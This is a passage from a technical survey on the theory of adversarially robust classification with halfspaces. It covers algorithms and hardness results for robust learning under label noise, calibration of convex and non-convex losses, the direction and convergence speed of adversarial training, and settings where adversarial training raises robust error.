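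For halfspaces, D is d + 1, so robust error of order d/n is achievable at every radius for which a perfectly robust halfspace exists. Together with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' lower bound, this determines the worst-case rate at r = γ up to a constant. The number of resamples Montasser's method needs is proportional to d for halfspaces but exponential in D for some other classes.

For norm balls, the new bounds improve on the bound for minimising robust training error over halfspaces by only a logarithmic factor. The bagged classifier is also a vote among halfspaces, so its boundary need not be flat and the dual norm no longer gives its exact robust error. The new bounds are more useful for attacks that norm balls describe badly. Cullina and colleagues' result requires the same symmetric, convex set of perturbations around every input, whereas the 2026 results allow any known set for each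 input, including the word deletions that Globerson and Roweis studied. Both methods assume that the learner can minimise robust training error on each resample, which can take prohibitively long when some labels are wrong.

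## From 2019: learning when some labels are wrong

How long it takes to minimise robust error on a training set depends mostly on the labels. If some halfspace classifies every training example correctly under all attacks of radius r, with a little distance to spare, the learner can find one quickly. By the worst-score formula, it needs weights and an offset that satisfy

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 + r‖w‖∗

for every example. These conditions are convex, so standard solvers handle them in polynomial time, and for ℓ∞ attacks they amount to a linear program. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan gave a polynomial-time algorithm for ℓ∞ attacks in 2019. A year later Montasser, Goel, Diakonikolas and Srebro extended the result to a broad family of perturbation sets, including every ℓp ball.

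They also gave an efficient algorithm for random label noise, where each label is flipped independently with the same probability, below one half. This noise is mild because it shrinks the average of yx over many examples without changing its direction. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the average shrinks to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its clean value. Real labelling mistakes tend to cluster. If an annotator always mislabels one kind of image, the errors shift the average in a particular direction, and collecting more data doesn't help.

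### Agnostic and proper learning

Agnostic learning assumes nothing about how the labels arose. There may be no halfspace that fits them, so the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best one. A proper learner must output a halfspace, while an improper learner may output any classifier. Proper learning is useful here because the dual norm gives the exact robust error of a halfspace.

Finding the halfspace with the fewest errors on noisy data is NP-hard. The hard part is deciding which examples to discard. A learner who knew which labels were wrong could discard those examples and solve the easy problem above, but if 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, there are about 10⁸⁵ sets of 50 to choose from. Halfspaces in d dimensions can split n points in only about nᵈ ways, which rules out most of these sets, so exhaustive search is feasible in two dimensions but not in 784.

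A margin helps, but Ben-David and Simon showed in 2000 that the problem stays NP-hard for proper learners even if the running time is allowed to grow polynomially with 1/γ. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) therefore relaxed the goal for ℓ2. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the relaxed version to every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2.

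Suppose that all inputs have norm at most 1, and let OPT be the smallest robust error that any halfspace has at radius γ. The learner must output a halfspace whose robust error is at most

(1 + δ) OPT + ε

at the slightly smaller radius r = (1 − ν)γ. So γ is the distance that the best halfspace has to keep from its examples, and r is the attack radius that the learner's own halfspace has to withstand. If the best halfspace has a robust error of 5%, then δ = ν = 0.1 and ε = 1% allow the learner 6.5% at nine tenths of the radius.

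### Guessing which mistakes to learn from

The 2020 algorithm uses an online learner, which processes examples one at a time, like the perceptron. If some halfspace classifies every example with margin γ, the learner makes at most M mistakes, where a mistake is a failure to classify an example with margin r. For Gentile's online learners, M is of order p/(ν²γ²) for finite p and (log d)/(ν²γ²) for ℓ∞.

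On noisy data this guarantee fails, because no halfspace fits all the examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues restore it by luck. Their algorithm keeps a list of examples, empty at first, and feeds the online learner only from that list:

1. Run the online learner on the list to get weights w.
2. Collect all training examples that w fails to classify correctly with margin r. If there are none, output w.
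3. Otherwise toss a coin. On heads, output w.
4. On tails, pick one of the collected examples at random, add it to the list, and go back to the first step. After M + 1 additions, stop and output the current w.

A training example is bad if the best halfspace fails to classify it with margin γ. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are bad, and δ = 0.1. If w fails on more than 55 examples, some of them are not bad, and a random pick from its failures is not bad with probability at least 1/11. In general, this probability is at least δ/2. The coin must also come up tails, so a round uses an example that is not bad with probability at least δ/4. Once w fails on 55 or fewer examples, it is good enough, and the algorithm outputs it with probability ½, depending on the coin.

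If every round of a run goes well, the best halfspace classifies every example on the list with margin γ. The online learner also made a mistake on each of these examples when the algorithm added it. The learner can make at most M such mistakes, so the algorithm must find a good enough w before it adds M + 1 examples.

The probability of such a run is at least (δ/4)^(M+1). For δ = 0.1 and M = 4, this bound is about 1 in 100 million, so the learner repeats the procedure a few hundred million times and keeps the halfspace with the fewest failures. Each run takes little computation, and the runs are independent.

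### What the running time comes to

The running time is determined by the number of runs, which grows like (1/δ)^M. For fixed p, δ and ν, it is exponential in 1/γ², times a polynomial in d and 1/ε. For ℓ∞, the mistake bound contains log d, and raising a constant to a multiple of log d gives a power of d, so the time is of order d^(1/γ²). The table ignores constants and polynomial factors and takes d = 784.

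| Attack norm | Running time | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓp, fixed p | 2^(1/γ²) | 16 | about 10³⁰ |
| ℓ∞ | d^(1/γ²) | about 4 × 10¹¹ | about 10²⁸⁹ |

A margin of 0.1 is not unusually small, given the average ℓ2 distance of 0.08 in Fawzi and colleagues' digit experiment.

The ignored constants are also large. The mistake bound contains 1/ν², which is 100 for ν = 0.1, so even at γ = 0.5 the M in the guarantee is of order 400 instead of 4. These are worst-case figures, and a lucky run can finish early, but nobody could rely on the guarantee at such sizes. The number of examples is much less of a problem, since it is of order p/(ε²ν²γ²), or (log d)/(ε²ν²γ²) for ℓ∞.

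The 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues guessed the weights piece by piece, along the directions in which the misclassified examples vary most. The exponent in its running time was of order 1/(δγ²), up to logarithmic factors. The later algorithm replaces 1/δ with log(1/δ), which for δ = 0.01 reduces a factor of 100 to about 5.

Allowing a larger multiple of the best error can reduce the running time far more. A second algorithm in the 2019 paper guarantees an error of at most α times the best error plus ε, in time (1/ε) to a power of order 1/(αγ)². With γ = 0.1 and α = 5, that power is of order 4 instead of 100. If the best halfspace has an error of 1%, the algorithm's error is then at most 5% plus ε.

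### The lower bounds and the assumption that failed

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that a proper learner for ℓ∞ could not do much better. For some small constant ν and an error of up to 1.5 times the best, no proper learner runs in time

f(1/γ) · d^(o(1/γ²)) · poly(1/ε),

whatever the function f. In other words, the exponent of d has to grow in proportion to 1/γ².

The proof turns a hard puzzle, Label Cover, into a learning problem. The goal of the puzzle is to choose one label for each of k items so that many constraints hold. Trying every combination takes time of order n^k, where n is the size of the puzzle. The proof encodes a choice of labels as a weight vector with k nonzero weights of 1/k each. Each training example corresponds to the sum of the weights of labels that agree with each other, with a random sign attached.

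Suppose k = 100. If the constraints hold, the labels agree in groups of, say, four, and the score is a sum of 25 terms of size 0.04 with random signs, typically about 0.2. If no labels agree, the sum has 100 terms of size 0.01, and the score is typically about 0.1. A correct solution has twice the margin of a bad one, so a learner that can detect the difference solves the puzzle. Since the margin γ is of order 1/√k, k is of order 1/γ², and a learner with a smaller exponent of d would beat exhaustive search. Earlier reductions checked only a few weights at a time, which limited the ℓ∞ margin to order 1/k and gave a weaker bound.

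The theorem assumes that Label Cover is hard, and that assumption rests on a conjecture about 3SAT. A 3SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause lists up to three conditions and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause takes time exponential in n. Gap-ETH is the stronger conjecture that exponential time is needed even to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

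Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute ETH (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*). The algorithms count satisfying assignments in time 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Gap-ETH is also false, because an algorithm that decides satisfiability exactly can also tell the two kinds of formula apart.

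The ℓ∞ theorem is still a valid deduction, but it no longer rules anything out. The 2020 paper presented it as proof that ℓ∞ attacks make proper learning harder than ℓ2 attacks do. The only remaining support for that claim is the difference between the known algorithms.

The ℓ2 lower bound is less affected. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that, under the randomised version of ETH, a proper learner with any constant-factor guarantee needs about 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))) time. Their proof used ETH only to conclude that the gap version of 3SAT takes nearly exponential time, say 2^(n^0.999). Brunner and colleagues derive this kind of hardness from an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt (1990). The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0, and the new algorithms do not contradict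 it. The ℓ2 bound should therefore still hold under the randomised form of that hypothesis.

The same repair does not work directly for ℓ∞, because the ℓ∞ theorem allows any dependence on 1/γ, while Brunner and colleagues' transfer theorem covers only running times with a specific dependence on the parameter.

The 2019 paper also shows that if a proper learner could match the best halfspace up to ε, with δ = 0, in time f(1/γ) · poly(d, 1/ε), it would give an unexpectedly fast way to find k mutually connected points in a network. The refutation of ETH does not provide such a method, so this obstacle remains.

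The refutation also doesn't make learning halfspaces any faster, because the reductions turn a fast learner into a fast 3SAT algorithm, not the other way round. The new 3SAT algorithms have no practical use yet. Dias and Lima (2026) traced the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. The proven running time beats trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

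### Why convex losses can favour the boundary

Most learners avoid the exponential search by minimising a convex surrogate loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss, which takes polynomial time. However, the resulting classifier may not have a small robust error. A loss is calibrated for the robust error if, at each input, bringing the expected loss close to its minimum always brings the probability of a robust error close to its minimum. Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust error of linear classifiers under ℓ2 attacks.

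The reason can be seen at an input whose two labels are equally likely. Let s be the score before multiplying by the label, with weights of length 1, so that |s| is the distance to the boundary. If |s| is at most r, the adversary can cause an error whichever label is drawn. If |s| is larger than r, the adversary cannot cause an error for one of the two labels, so the probability of a robust error is ½. A learner should therefore keep such an input more than r from the boundary, on either side.

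The expected surrogate loss at this input is the average of φ(s) and φ(−s), where φ is the loss. If φ is convex, this average is also convex and takes the same value at s and −s, so it has a minimum at s = 0, where the input lies on the boundary. The table shows the expected losses for r = 0.5.

| Score s | Probability of a robust error | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Ramp loss, shifted by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
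| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The hinge loss is the same at all three positions, and the logistic loss is lowest at the worst one. The shifted ramp loss, which is not convex, is lowest at the safe one. With a shift of β, it equals 1 for scores below β − 1, 0 for scores above β + 1, and falls in a straight line in between. Because it cannot exceed 1, moving an input further to the wrong side eventually adds no loss, while moving it to the right side still reduces the loss. Bao and colleagues show that, for inputs of length at most 1, the ramp loss is calibrated if β lies between 1 − r and 1 + r. The sigmoid loss, which is similar but smooth, is calibrated for every positive shift. Without a shift, neither loss is calibrated, because φ(s) and φ(−s) always add up to 1.

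Coin-toss labels are the extreme case, and convex losses can work when one label is clearly more likely at every input. Under Massart's noise condition, the probabilities of the two labels differ by at least a fixed amount ξ at every input. The hinge loss is then calibrated for any ξ > 0, but the logistic loss requires ξ to exceed tanh(r/2), where r is the attack radius, because an attack can otherwise overcome the score that minimizes the loss. For example, if the more likely label has probability 60%, that score is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which is too small to withstand an attack of radius 0.5. The more likely label must have a probability above about 62% for r = 0.5, and above about 52.5% for r = 0.1.

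Bao and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clouds of points in the plane. They relabelled the positive points closest to the other class as negative, then computed the best linear classifier under each loss. The hinge loss left 10.4% of the points within 0.1 of the decision boundary, where an attack of that radius can change the answer, compared with 1.2% for the ramp loss. The hinge classifier made fewer errors without an attack. They designed the data to bring out the difference, so the ratio is a poor guide to ordinary problems.

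Their test on MNIST digits gave more moderate results, and avoiding the logistic loss mattered more there than avoiding convexity. They trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from each of the other digits and measured robust error at r = 0.1. The logistic loss had errors between 26% and 32% across the nine tasks, and the ramp loss between 3% and 23%. The hinge loss came within 2.5 percentage points of the ramp loss on every task except 0 against 1, where the hinge loss had an error of 8.7% and the ramp loss 3.4%. The sigmoid loss, though calibrated, did worse than the hinge loss on most tasks.

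Calibration does not always imply consistency, the property that a classifier's robust error approaches its minimum whenever its expected surrogate loss does. A learner has to choose one weight vector for all inputs, and there may be no single vector that suits every input. The original 2020 paper claimed that calibration was enough, but Awasthi, Frank, Mao, Mohri and Zhong found a counterexample in 2021, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in their corrigendum. Awasthi and colleagues also showed that calibrated losses are consistent in the already easy case where some linear classifier has no robust error.

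### Guarantees for adversarial training and a consistent method

A loss that is not calibrated can still lead to a reasonable classifier. In 2021 Zou, Frei and Gu analysed adversarial training with the logistic loss on data with arbitrary label noise, for input distributions that are not too concentrated in any direction. For ℓ2 attacks, the classifier's robust error is at most of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is now the best robust error of any halfspace at the same radius r. With a sigmoid-shaped loss, which is not convex, the bound improves to a constant times OPT. If OPT is 1%, the two bounds are 10% and 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

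For ℓ∞ attacks, the bounds depend on the dimension d. They are d^(1/4)√OPT + √d·OPT for the logistic loss and d^(1/4)·OPT for the sigmoid-shaped one. With 784 features and an OPT of 1%, these come to 81% and about 5%. The first is useless, since a classifier that ignores its input gets at most 50% wrong when the classes are equally common. Both are upper bounds, so adversarial training may do better.

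None of these bounds approaches OPT as the data accumulate. In 2024, Dohmatob proposed a method whose bound does, for attacks in any norm and under mild conditions on the distribution. It minimises a smoothed version of the robust loss. The exact robust loss drops from 1 to 0 when an example's distance from the boundary reaches r, and the method replaces this drop with a slope that becomes steeper as the sample grows. The excess robust error can be as small as order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, for n examples. With 784 features and 78,400 examples, √(d/n) is 0.1. But a steeper slope makes the smoothed loss more rugged, and the theorem gives no way to find its minimum, so the computational problem remains unsolved.

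### Classifiers that need not be linear

Improper learners can be much faster. For ℓ2 margins, Diakonikolas and colleagues describe earlier improper algorithms whose running time is exponential in 1/γ instead of 1/γ². Ignoring constants, for γ = 0.1 that is about 1,000 instead of 10³⁰. These algorithms also need exponentially many examples, and they guarantee only a small ordinary error. Their classifiers have curved boundaries, so robust error need not equal margin error, and a low ordinary error does not imply a low robust error.

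For such classifiers, theorists measure robustness by the boundary volume at radius r. This is the probability that some perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most r changes the classifier's answer on a random input, whether or not that answer was right. An input counts towards the robust error exactly when the classifier gets it wrong or such a perturbation can change the answer. The robust error is therefore at least the larger of the ordinary error and the boundary volume, and at most their sum.

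Halfspaces have a small boundary volume when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The distance to a boundary through the origin is then the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so the boundary volume is about 0.8r, or 0.8% for r = 0.01. Polynomial classifiers can have a much larger boundary volume. For example, a classifier that returns the sign of the product of the first 100 coordinates changes its output whenever any one of them changes sign, and the probability that at least one lies within 0.01 of zero is 55%.

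The fastest known agnostic method for halfspaces, polynomial regression, produces a polynomial classifier instead of a halfspace. It fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² to the labels and thresholds its value. When the inputs are normally distributed, its error is at most ε above that of the best halfspace, and its running time is d to a power of about 1/ε². The worst-case algorithms for margins do not help on such inputs. Normal inputs in d dimensions have length about √d, so a distance of 1 from the boundary is a relative margin γ of about 1/√d, which makes 1/γ² about d.

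Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, make the output of polynomial regression robust without increasing the time by much. Their inputs may follow any log-concave distribution with light tails and the same variance in every direction, such as a normal distribution or a uniform one on a cube. The algorithm has three stages:

- **Fitting.** It fits the polynomial under two extra constraints, both about random noise, which is easier to handle than a worst-case attack. Noise must rarely change the answer, and very few inputs may be isolated, meaning that the answer changes under most random perturbations.
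- **Thresholding.** A random threshold satisfies all the requirements on average, but perhaps no single threshold satisfies them together. A mixture of four thresholds does. The algorithm cuts the space into four slabs across a random direction and uses a different threshold in each. More slabs would create more boundary.
- **Correcting.** Before it answers, the final classifier tries random perturbations of the input, and it reverses its answer if most of the neighbours disagree.

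The correction removes small regions where the polynomial's answer differs from its answer at surrounding points. It does little harm if the target is a halfspace, because the boundary is flat and at least half of any input's random neighbours lie on the same side as the input.

The correction fails for other shapes. In a band between two parallel boundaries r/100 apart, almost all random neighbours of a point lie outside the band, so the correction erases it. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, use a different method to compete with the best classifier, of any shape, whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. For normally distributed inputs, K = 1 covers all halfspaces, and K of order √(log m) covers all intersections of m halfspaces.

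The direct approach would be to fit a polynomial and limit the difference between its largest and smallest value in the ball around each input. Computing those extremes is NP-hard in general. The 2026 algorithm instead fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a, and uses Q(x, 0) for its predictions. It requires Q to rise with a at least as fast as it can change with x:

‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

For any point z within distance r of x, the straight path from (x, r) to (z, 0) lowers a by r and moves x by at most r. Q cannot rise along this path, so Q(z, 0) is at most Q(x, r). The same argument starting from (x, −r) shows that Q(z, 0) is at least Q(x, −r). Every prediction in the ball therefore lies between these two values, which the learner gets without any search.

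The requirement on Q is convex, so the learner can impose it during training, along with a limit of order Kr on the average width of the bracket. The threshold is chosen at random between 0 and 1, and the answer can change within the ball only if the threshold falls inside the bracket, so the average width bounds the average boundary volume. The actual algorithm enforces the requirement approximately and then smooths the polynomial. It also combines several thresholds to keep the error within ε of the best. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra variable.

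The table compares the two algorithms. "Best error" refers to ordinary error, without an attack, and the exponents leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm (2025) | Algorithm of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Log-concave, light tails | Normal |
| Benchmark | Best halfspace | Best classifier with boundary volume at most Kr at every r |
| Error | Best error + O(ε) | Best error + ε |
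| Boundary volume at r | O(r + ε) | O(Kr) |
| Exponent of d in the running time | 1/ε² | K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴ |

For K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the 2026 exponent is about 200 at r = 0.1 and 2,600 at r = 0.5, while the 2025 exponent is 100 at any radius. Even an exponent of 100 is far too large to be practical with 784 features. A lower bound for algorithms that work only with estimated averages suggests that the term 1/ε² is close to the best possible.

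For halfspaces and normal inputs, proper learning is now nearly as efficient as improper learning. Until recently the best proper algorithm had an exponent of order 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1. In 2026 Tikhonov and Vasilyan reduced it to order log(1/ε)/ε², or about 230. Their method outputs a halfspace, so its boundary volume is at most 0.8r without any correction. The newer improper algorithm still has an advantage when a robust classifier of some other shape fits the labels better than any halfspace.

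## From 2019: which separator adversarial training finds

Convex losses are not calibrated for robust error when labels are noisy, but they are safer on data that some linear classifier separates even under attack. On such data, the robust training loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero, and a classifier with a small enough loss makes no robust mistakes on the training set. Usually many classifiers achieve this, and they can behave very differently on new inputs. The one a learner finds depends on the attack it trains against and the algorithm that minimises the loss.

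The algorithm here is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is the adversarial logistic loss. For an attack of radius r in any norm, it is the sum over training examples of

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + r‖w‖∗)).

Unless stated otherwise, boundaries in this section pass through the origin, and γ is the largest margin such a boundary can have on the training data.

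The loss is convex because, for a linear model, the logistic loss at any fixed perturbed input is convex in w, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Convexity also follows from the formula, because the exponent is a linear function of w plus a multiple of a norm, which is convex, and ln(1 + eᵘ) is convex and increasing in u. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so neither argument carries over.

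The loss is convex but may have no minimum. If r < γ, some w gives every example a positive score under attack. Doubling w doubles those scores and lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can converge. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, use the exponential loss, which behaves almost identically to this one when scores are large. They prove that if r > γ, the loss has a single finite minimiser, which ordinary training would also reach with a suitable penalty on ‖w‖∗.

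### The robust maximum-margin direction

As the weights grow, the examples with the lowest scores take over the training. The gradient from an example with score 10 is about e⁵ ≈ 150 times as strong as that from an example with score 15. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that ordinary gradient descent on separable data therefore converges in direction to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier. Adversarial training does the same with the perturbed examples. Its limit is the robust maximum-margin direction, the w of Euclidean length 1 that maximises

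the smallest value of y(w·x) − r‖w‖∗ over the examples.

The maximum is the robust margin. In its definition, ‖w‖∗ comes from the attack and the Euclidean norm comes from gradient descent, whose steps are measured in that norm.

An ℓ2 attack subtracts r from the margin of every candidate w, so the best direction stays the same and the robust margin is γ − r. The same was true of Salehi and Hassibi's classifier when all its radii were equal. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts r‖w‖₁, which is smaller when the weights are sparse, so the best direction can shift towards sparser weights.

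Feng and Paudice give an example with two positive points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/4. The ordinary direction runs from the origin to the nearest point of the convex hull, which is (1/2, 1/4), so the direction is (2, 1)/√5 and the ordinary margin is √5/4 ≈ 0.559. Against weights that are both positive, the attack subtracts 1/4 from every coordinate, which moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The nearest point is now (1/4, 0), so the robust direction is (1, 0), with a robust margin of 0.25. The ordinary direction has ‖w‖₁ = 3/√5, so its robust margin is 0.559 − 0.335 = 0.224.

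The same calculation at other radii shows the direction turning gradually.

| ℓ∞ radius r | Robust direction (unscaled) | Its robust margin | Robust margin of (2, 1)/√5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.15) | 0.427 | 0.425 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.05) | 0.304 | 0.291 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| 0.45 | (1, 0) | 0.050 | −0.045 |

At r = 0.25, both directions classify both points correctly under every allowed attack. The robust direction tolerates larger attacks, but the ordinary one fails on the training data only when r exceeds about 0.417.

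Each coordinate of the nearest point shrinks by r and stops at zero. The best robust linear classifier for two normal classes shrinks the mean in the same way. No such simple rule holds when several examples pull in different directions. Li and colleagues show that the limit is then a maximum-margin classifier for a mixture of two norms, and that it approaches the ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifier as r rises towards γ. Adversarial training does not always change the direction. In their four-point test, the direction from ordinary training was already (0, 1), which no ℓ∞ attack can make sparser.

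### How long it takes to get there

Charles and colleagues prove that, under ℓ2 attacks, the average robust loss after t steps of adversarial training is at most of order ln(t)²/t. Once this average falls below (ln 2)/n, every example's robust loss is below ln 2, so no allowed attack can push any training example across the boundary. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in n and 1/(γ − r).

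Ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially longer than adversarial training to reach the same margin. Suppose the only example is (1, 0), with label +1, and training starts from the weights (0, 10) with step size 1. Ordinary gradients point along the first axis, so the second weight stays at 10, and the first has to reach about 20.6 before the margin is 0.9. The first weight grows like ln t, so this takes about 930 million steps. Adversarial training with r = 0.9 takes 13 steps. The attack moves the input backwards along w, so each step also subtracts part of the current w, which shrinks the useless second weight.

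In the theorem as Charles and colleagues printed it, ordinary training takes even longer, exp(c/(1 − r)) steps starting from (0, c). That can't be right, because for c = 1 and r = 0.4 a single step already gives a margin of 0.45. The correct time is of order exp(rc/√(1 − r²)), still exponential in c. The starting point is also contrived. From w = 0, ordinary training would find the right direction after one step.

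The gradient steps matter as much as the adversarial examples. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner who collects perturbed examples and, in each round, switches to an arbitrary linear classifier that separates everything collected so far. In the worst case, the classifier's margin stays small for a number of rounds exponential in d, because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far apart, and a new perturbed example may rule out at most one of them.

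Li and colleagues studied the direction of the weights instead of the margin. With ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training has the same limit direction as ordinary training but can approach it much faster. If the learner plans T steps and sets r below γ by a gap of order 1/√T, the error in direction is of order 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training. When r is close to γ, the robust scores stay low even for long weight vectors, so the gradients do not fade and the weights keep growing, while the part of w that points the wrong way stays bounded. The learner would have to know γ in advance to choose this r, and a slightly too large r gives a finite minimiser instead.

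For other norms, Li and colleagues proved convergence to the robust maximum-margin direction, but only with very small steps. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the step size they allow shrinks exponentially with √d. Feng and Paudice later proved that gradient descent converges to the robust direction with any constant step size. After t steps, its distance from that direction is at most of order ln ln t/ln t, whereas the earlier bound was 1/√(ln t).

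Their two-point example shows that the new rate is the best possible. Under attack the points are (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), so with weights (a, b) their scores are a/4 and (a + b)/4. Both points increase a, which grows like 4 ln t. Only the second point increases b, at a rate smaller than a's by a factor of about exp(−b/4), so b grows like 4 ln ln t. The ratio b/a tends to 0, as it should, but slowly. It is about 0.2 after a million steps and about 0.12 after a trillion, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary direction. Stopping early loses little here, since a ratio of 0.2 already gives a robust margin of 0.245 out of a possible 0.25.

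On any one data set, the training loss falls roughly like 1/t, but Feng and Paudice prove that no rate holds for all data sets at once. For every r below 2 and every large enough number of steps T, they construct a single example on which the robust loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on r, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss also goes up infinitely often. Ordinary logistic regression has neither problem. Its loss eventually falls at every step, and with a step size proportional to T it can be as low as order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

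The bad example has one coordinate equal to 2 and a huge number of tiny ones, all smaller than r. The robust direction ignores the tiny coordinates. But the first training step gives each a small positive weight, the attack then reverses the gradient, the next step overshoots, and the weights keep jumping across zero. Each jump has little effect alone, but r‖w‖₁ sums the sizes of all the weights. Defeating 100 training steps this way takes 1.6 billion tiny coordinates, so the theorem limits what one can prove in general but has little bearing on a data set with 784 features.

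### When adversarial training hurts

All these results concern the training set. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) gives a case where adversarial training finds exactly the classifier it is supposed to, but that classifier is less robust on new examples than the one standard training finds.

In their model, the first coordinate is γ for positive examples and −γ for negative ones. The other d − 1 coordinates are independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The true rule depends only on the first coordinate and has margin γ. The adversary may change only that coordinate, by less than γ, so it never changes a true label. The attack radius is r₀ in training and r at test time.

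With fewer than d − 1 examples, the noise alone can separate the two classes in the training set. Let v be the unit vector that does this with the largest margin, m. When d is much larger than n, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and about σ√d long, and m is close to σ√(d/n), the length of the average of n such vectors.

The robust maximum-margin classifier has weights (a, bv) with a² + b² = 1. The lowest training score under attack is

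a(γ − r₀) + bm,

which is largest when a and b are in the ratio γ − r₀ to m. The weights are therefore proportional to (γ − r₀, mv). On a new example the first coordinate contributes (γ − r₀)(γ − r) to the score after the attack, and the noise contributes a normal variable with standard deviation σm. This gives

robust error = Φ(−(γ − r₀)(γ − r)/(σm)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

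The error rises with r₀ for every r, including r = r₀. The table uses the dimensions of one of Clarysse and colleagues' simulations (d = 1,000, n = 50 and γ = 6), with σ = 1 and m = 4.47.

| Training radius r₀ | Error without an attack | Robust error at r = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | practically 0 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 16% |
| 4.5 | 2.2% | 31% |

A classifier trained against exactly the attack it will face misclassifies 31% of examples, while one trained without the attack misclassifies 2.2%. Training against the attack moves the two classes closer together along the only informative coordinate. The adversary can't perturb the noise coordinates, so they separate the training examples as well as before, and the classifier relies on them more.

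The effect disappears once there are too many training examples for the noise to separate, at around n = 2(d − 1). Both learners then put all their weight on the first coordinate and make no mistakes. In this model, adversarial training along the signal either hurts or makes no difference.

The harm comes from the shape of the attack. The formula also holds for ℓ1 attacks as long as the first weight is the largest, since such an attack puts its whole perturbation on that coordinate. Training against ℓ2 attacks leaves the classifier at the 2.2% in the top row. Training against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2 would reduce the robust error at r = 4.5 to practically zero. The noise weights are spread over 999 coordinates and have a large ℓ1 norm, so the margin that noise can offer falls from 4.47 to at most about 1.1. This improvement depends on the signal being in a single coordinate, which a learner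 would rarely know.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on photographs, using attacks that hide or degrade the object itself. In one test, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the adversary could brighten or darken the bird but not change the background. Adversarial training lowered the robust error when there were more than about 200 training images and raised it when there were fewer. With fewer images, it made the network's answers slightly harder to change but increased its errors on unaltered pictures by more. Early stopping did not remove the effect. In another test, the attack placed a black square on small photographs, and searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training made the result worse. The changes allowed in these attacks do not form norm balls, and the experiments do not contradict the usual finding that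 adversarial training helps against small changes to every pixel.

### Exact errors in high dimension

Clarysse and colleagues' formula requires a very simple data distribution. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) calculates the errors for a broader class of problems, in the limit where n and d grow with n/d fixed. Inputs are normally distributed, a noisy linear rule assigns the labels, and the perturbation set is an ellipsoid, so some directions can be easier to attack than others. The learner minimises a convex adversarial loss plus an ℓ2 penalty. Eight equations in eight unknowns determine the limiting errors exactly, and simulations already agree well with them at d = 1,000.

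The ordinary error depends only on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, adjusted for the features' different variances. Without label noise, the error is this angle divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° gives an error of 10%. The robust error also includes the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but the adversary can push across the boundary.

If all features have the same variance and are equally easy to attack, adversarial training does not help once data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that the ordinary and robust errors of adversarial training differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times d/n. Both methods converge to the same direction of w, and neither error depends on the length of w. This matches the result for ℓ2 attacks on separable data, although here the labels are noisy and no classifier separates the data.

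Adversarial training makes a lasting difference only when features differ. Suppose one block of features varies widely and another varies little, and an attack of a given length can fall on either. The low-variance block is more fragile because the same change is larger relative to its spread. Protecting the fragile block more during training raises the ordinary error, but it leaves fewer inputs close enough to the boundary for an attack to push them across. If the test attack is small enough, this reduction outweighs the rise in ordinary error, and the robust error falls. Protecting all features equally also works well, because the same perturbation already affects the fragile ones more.

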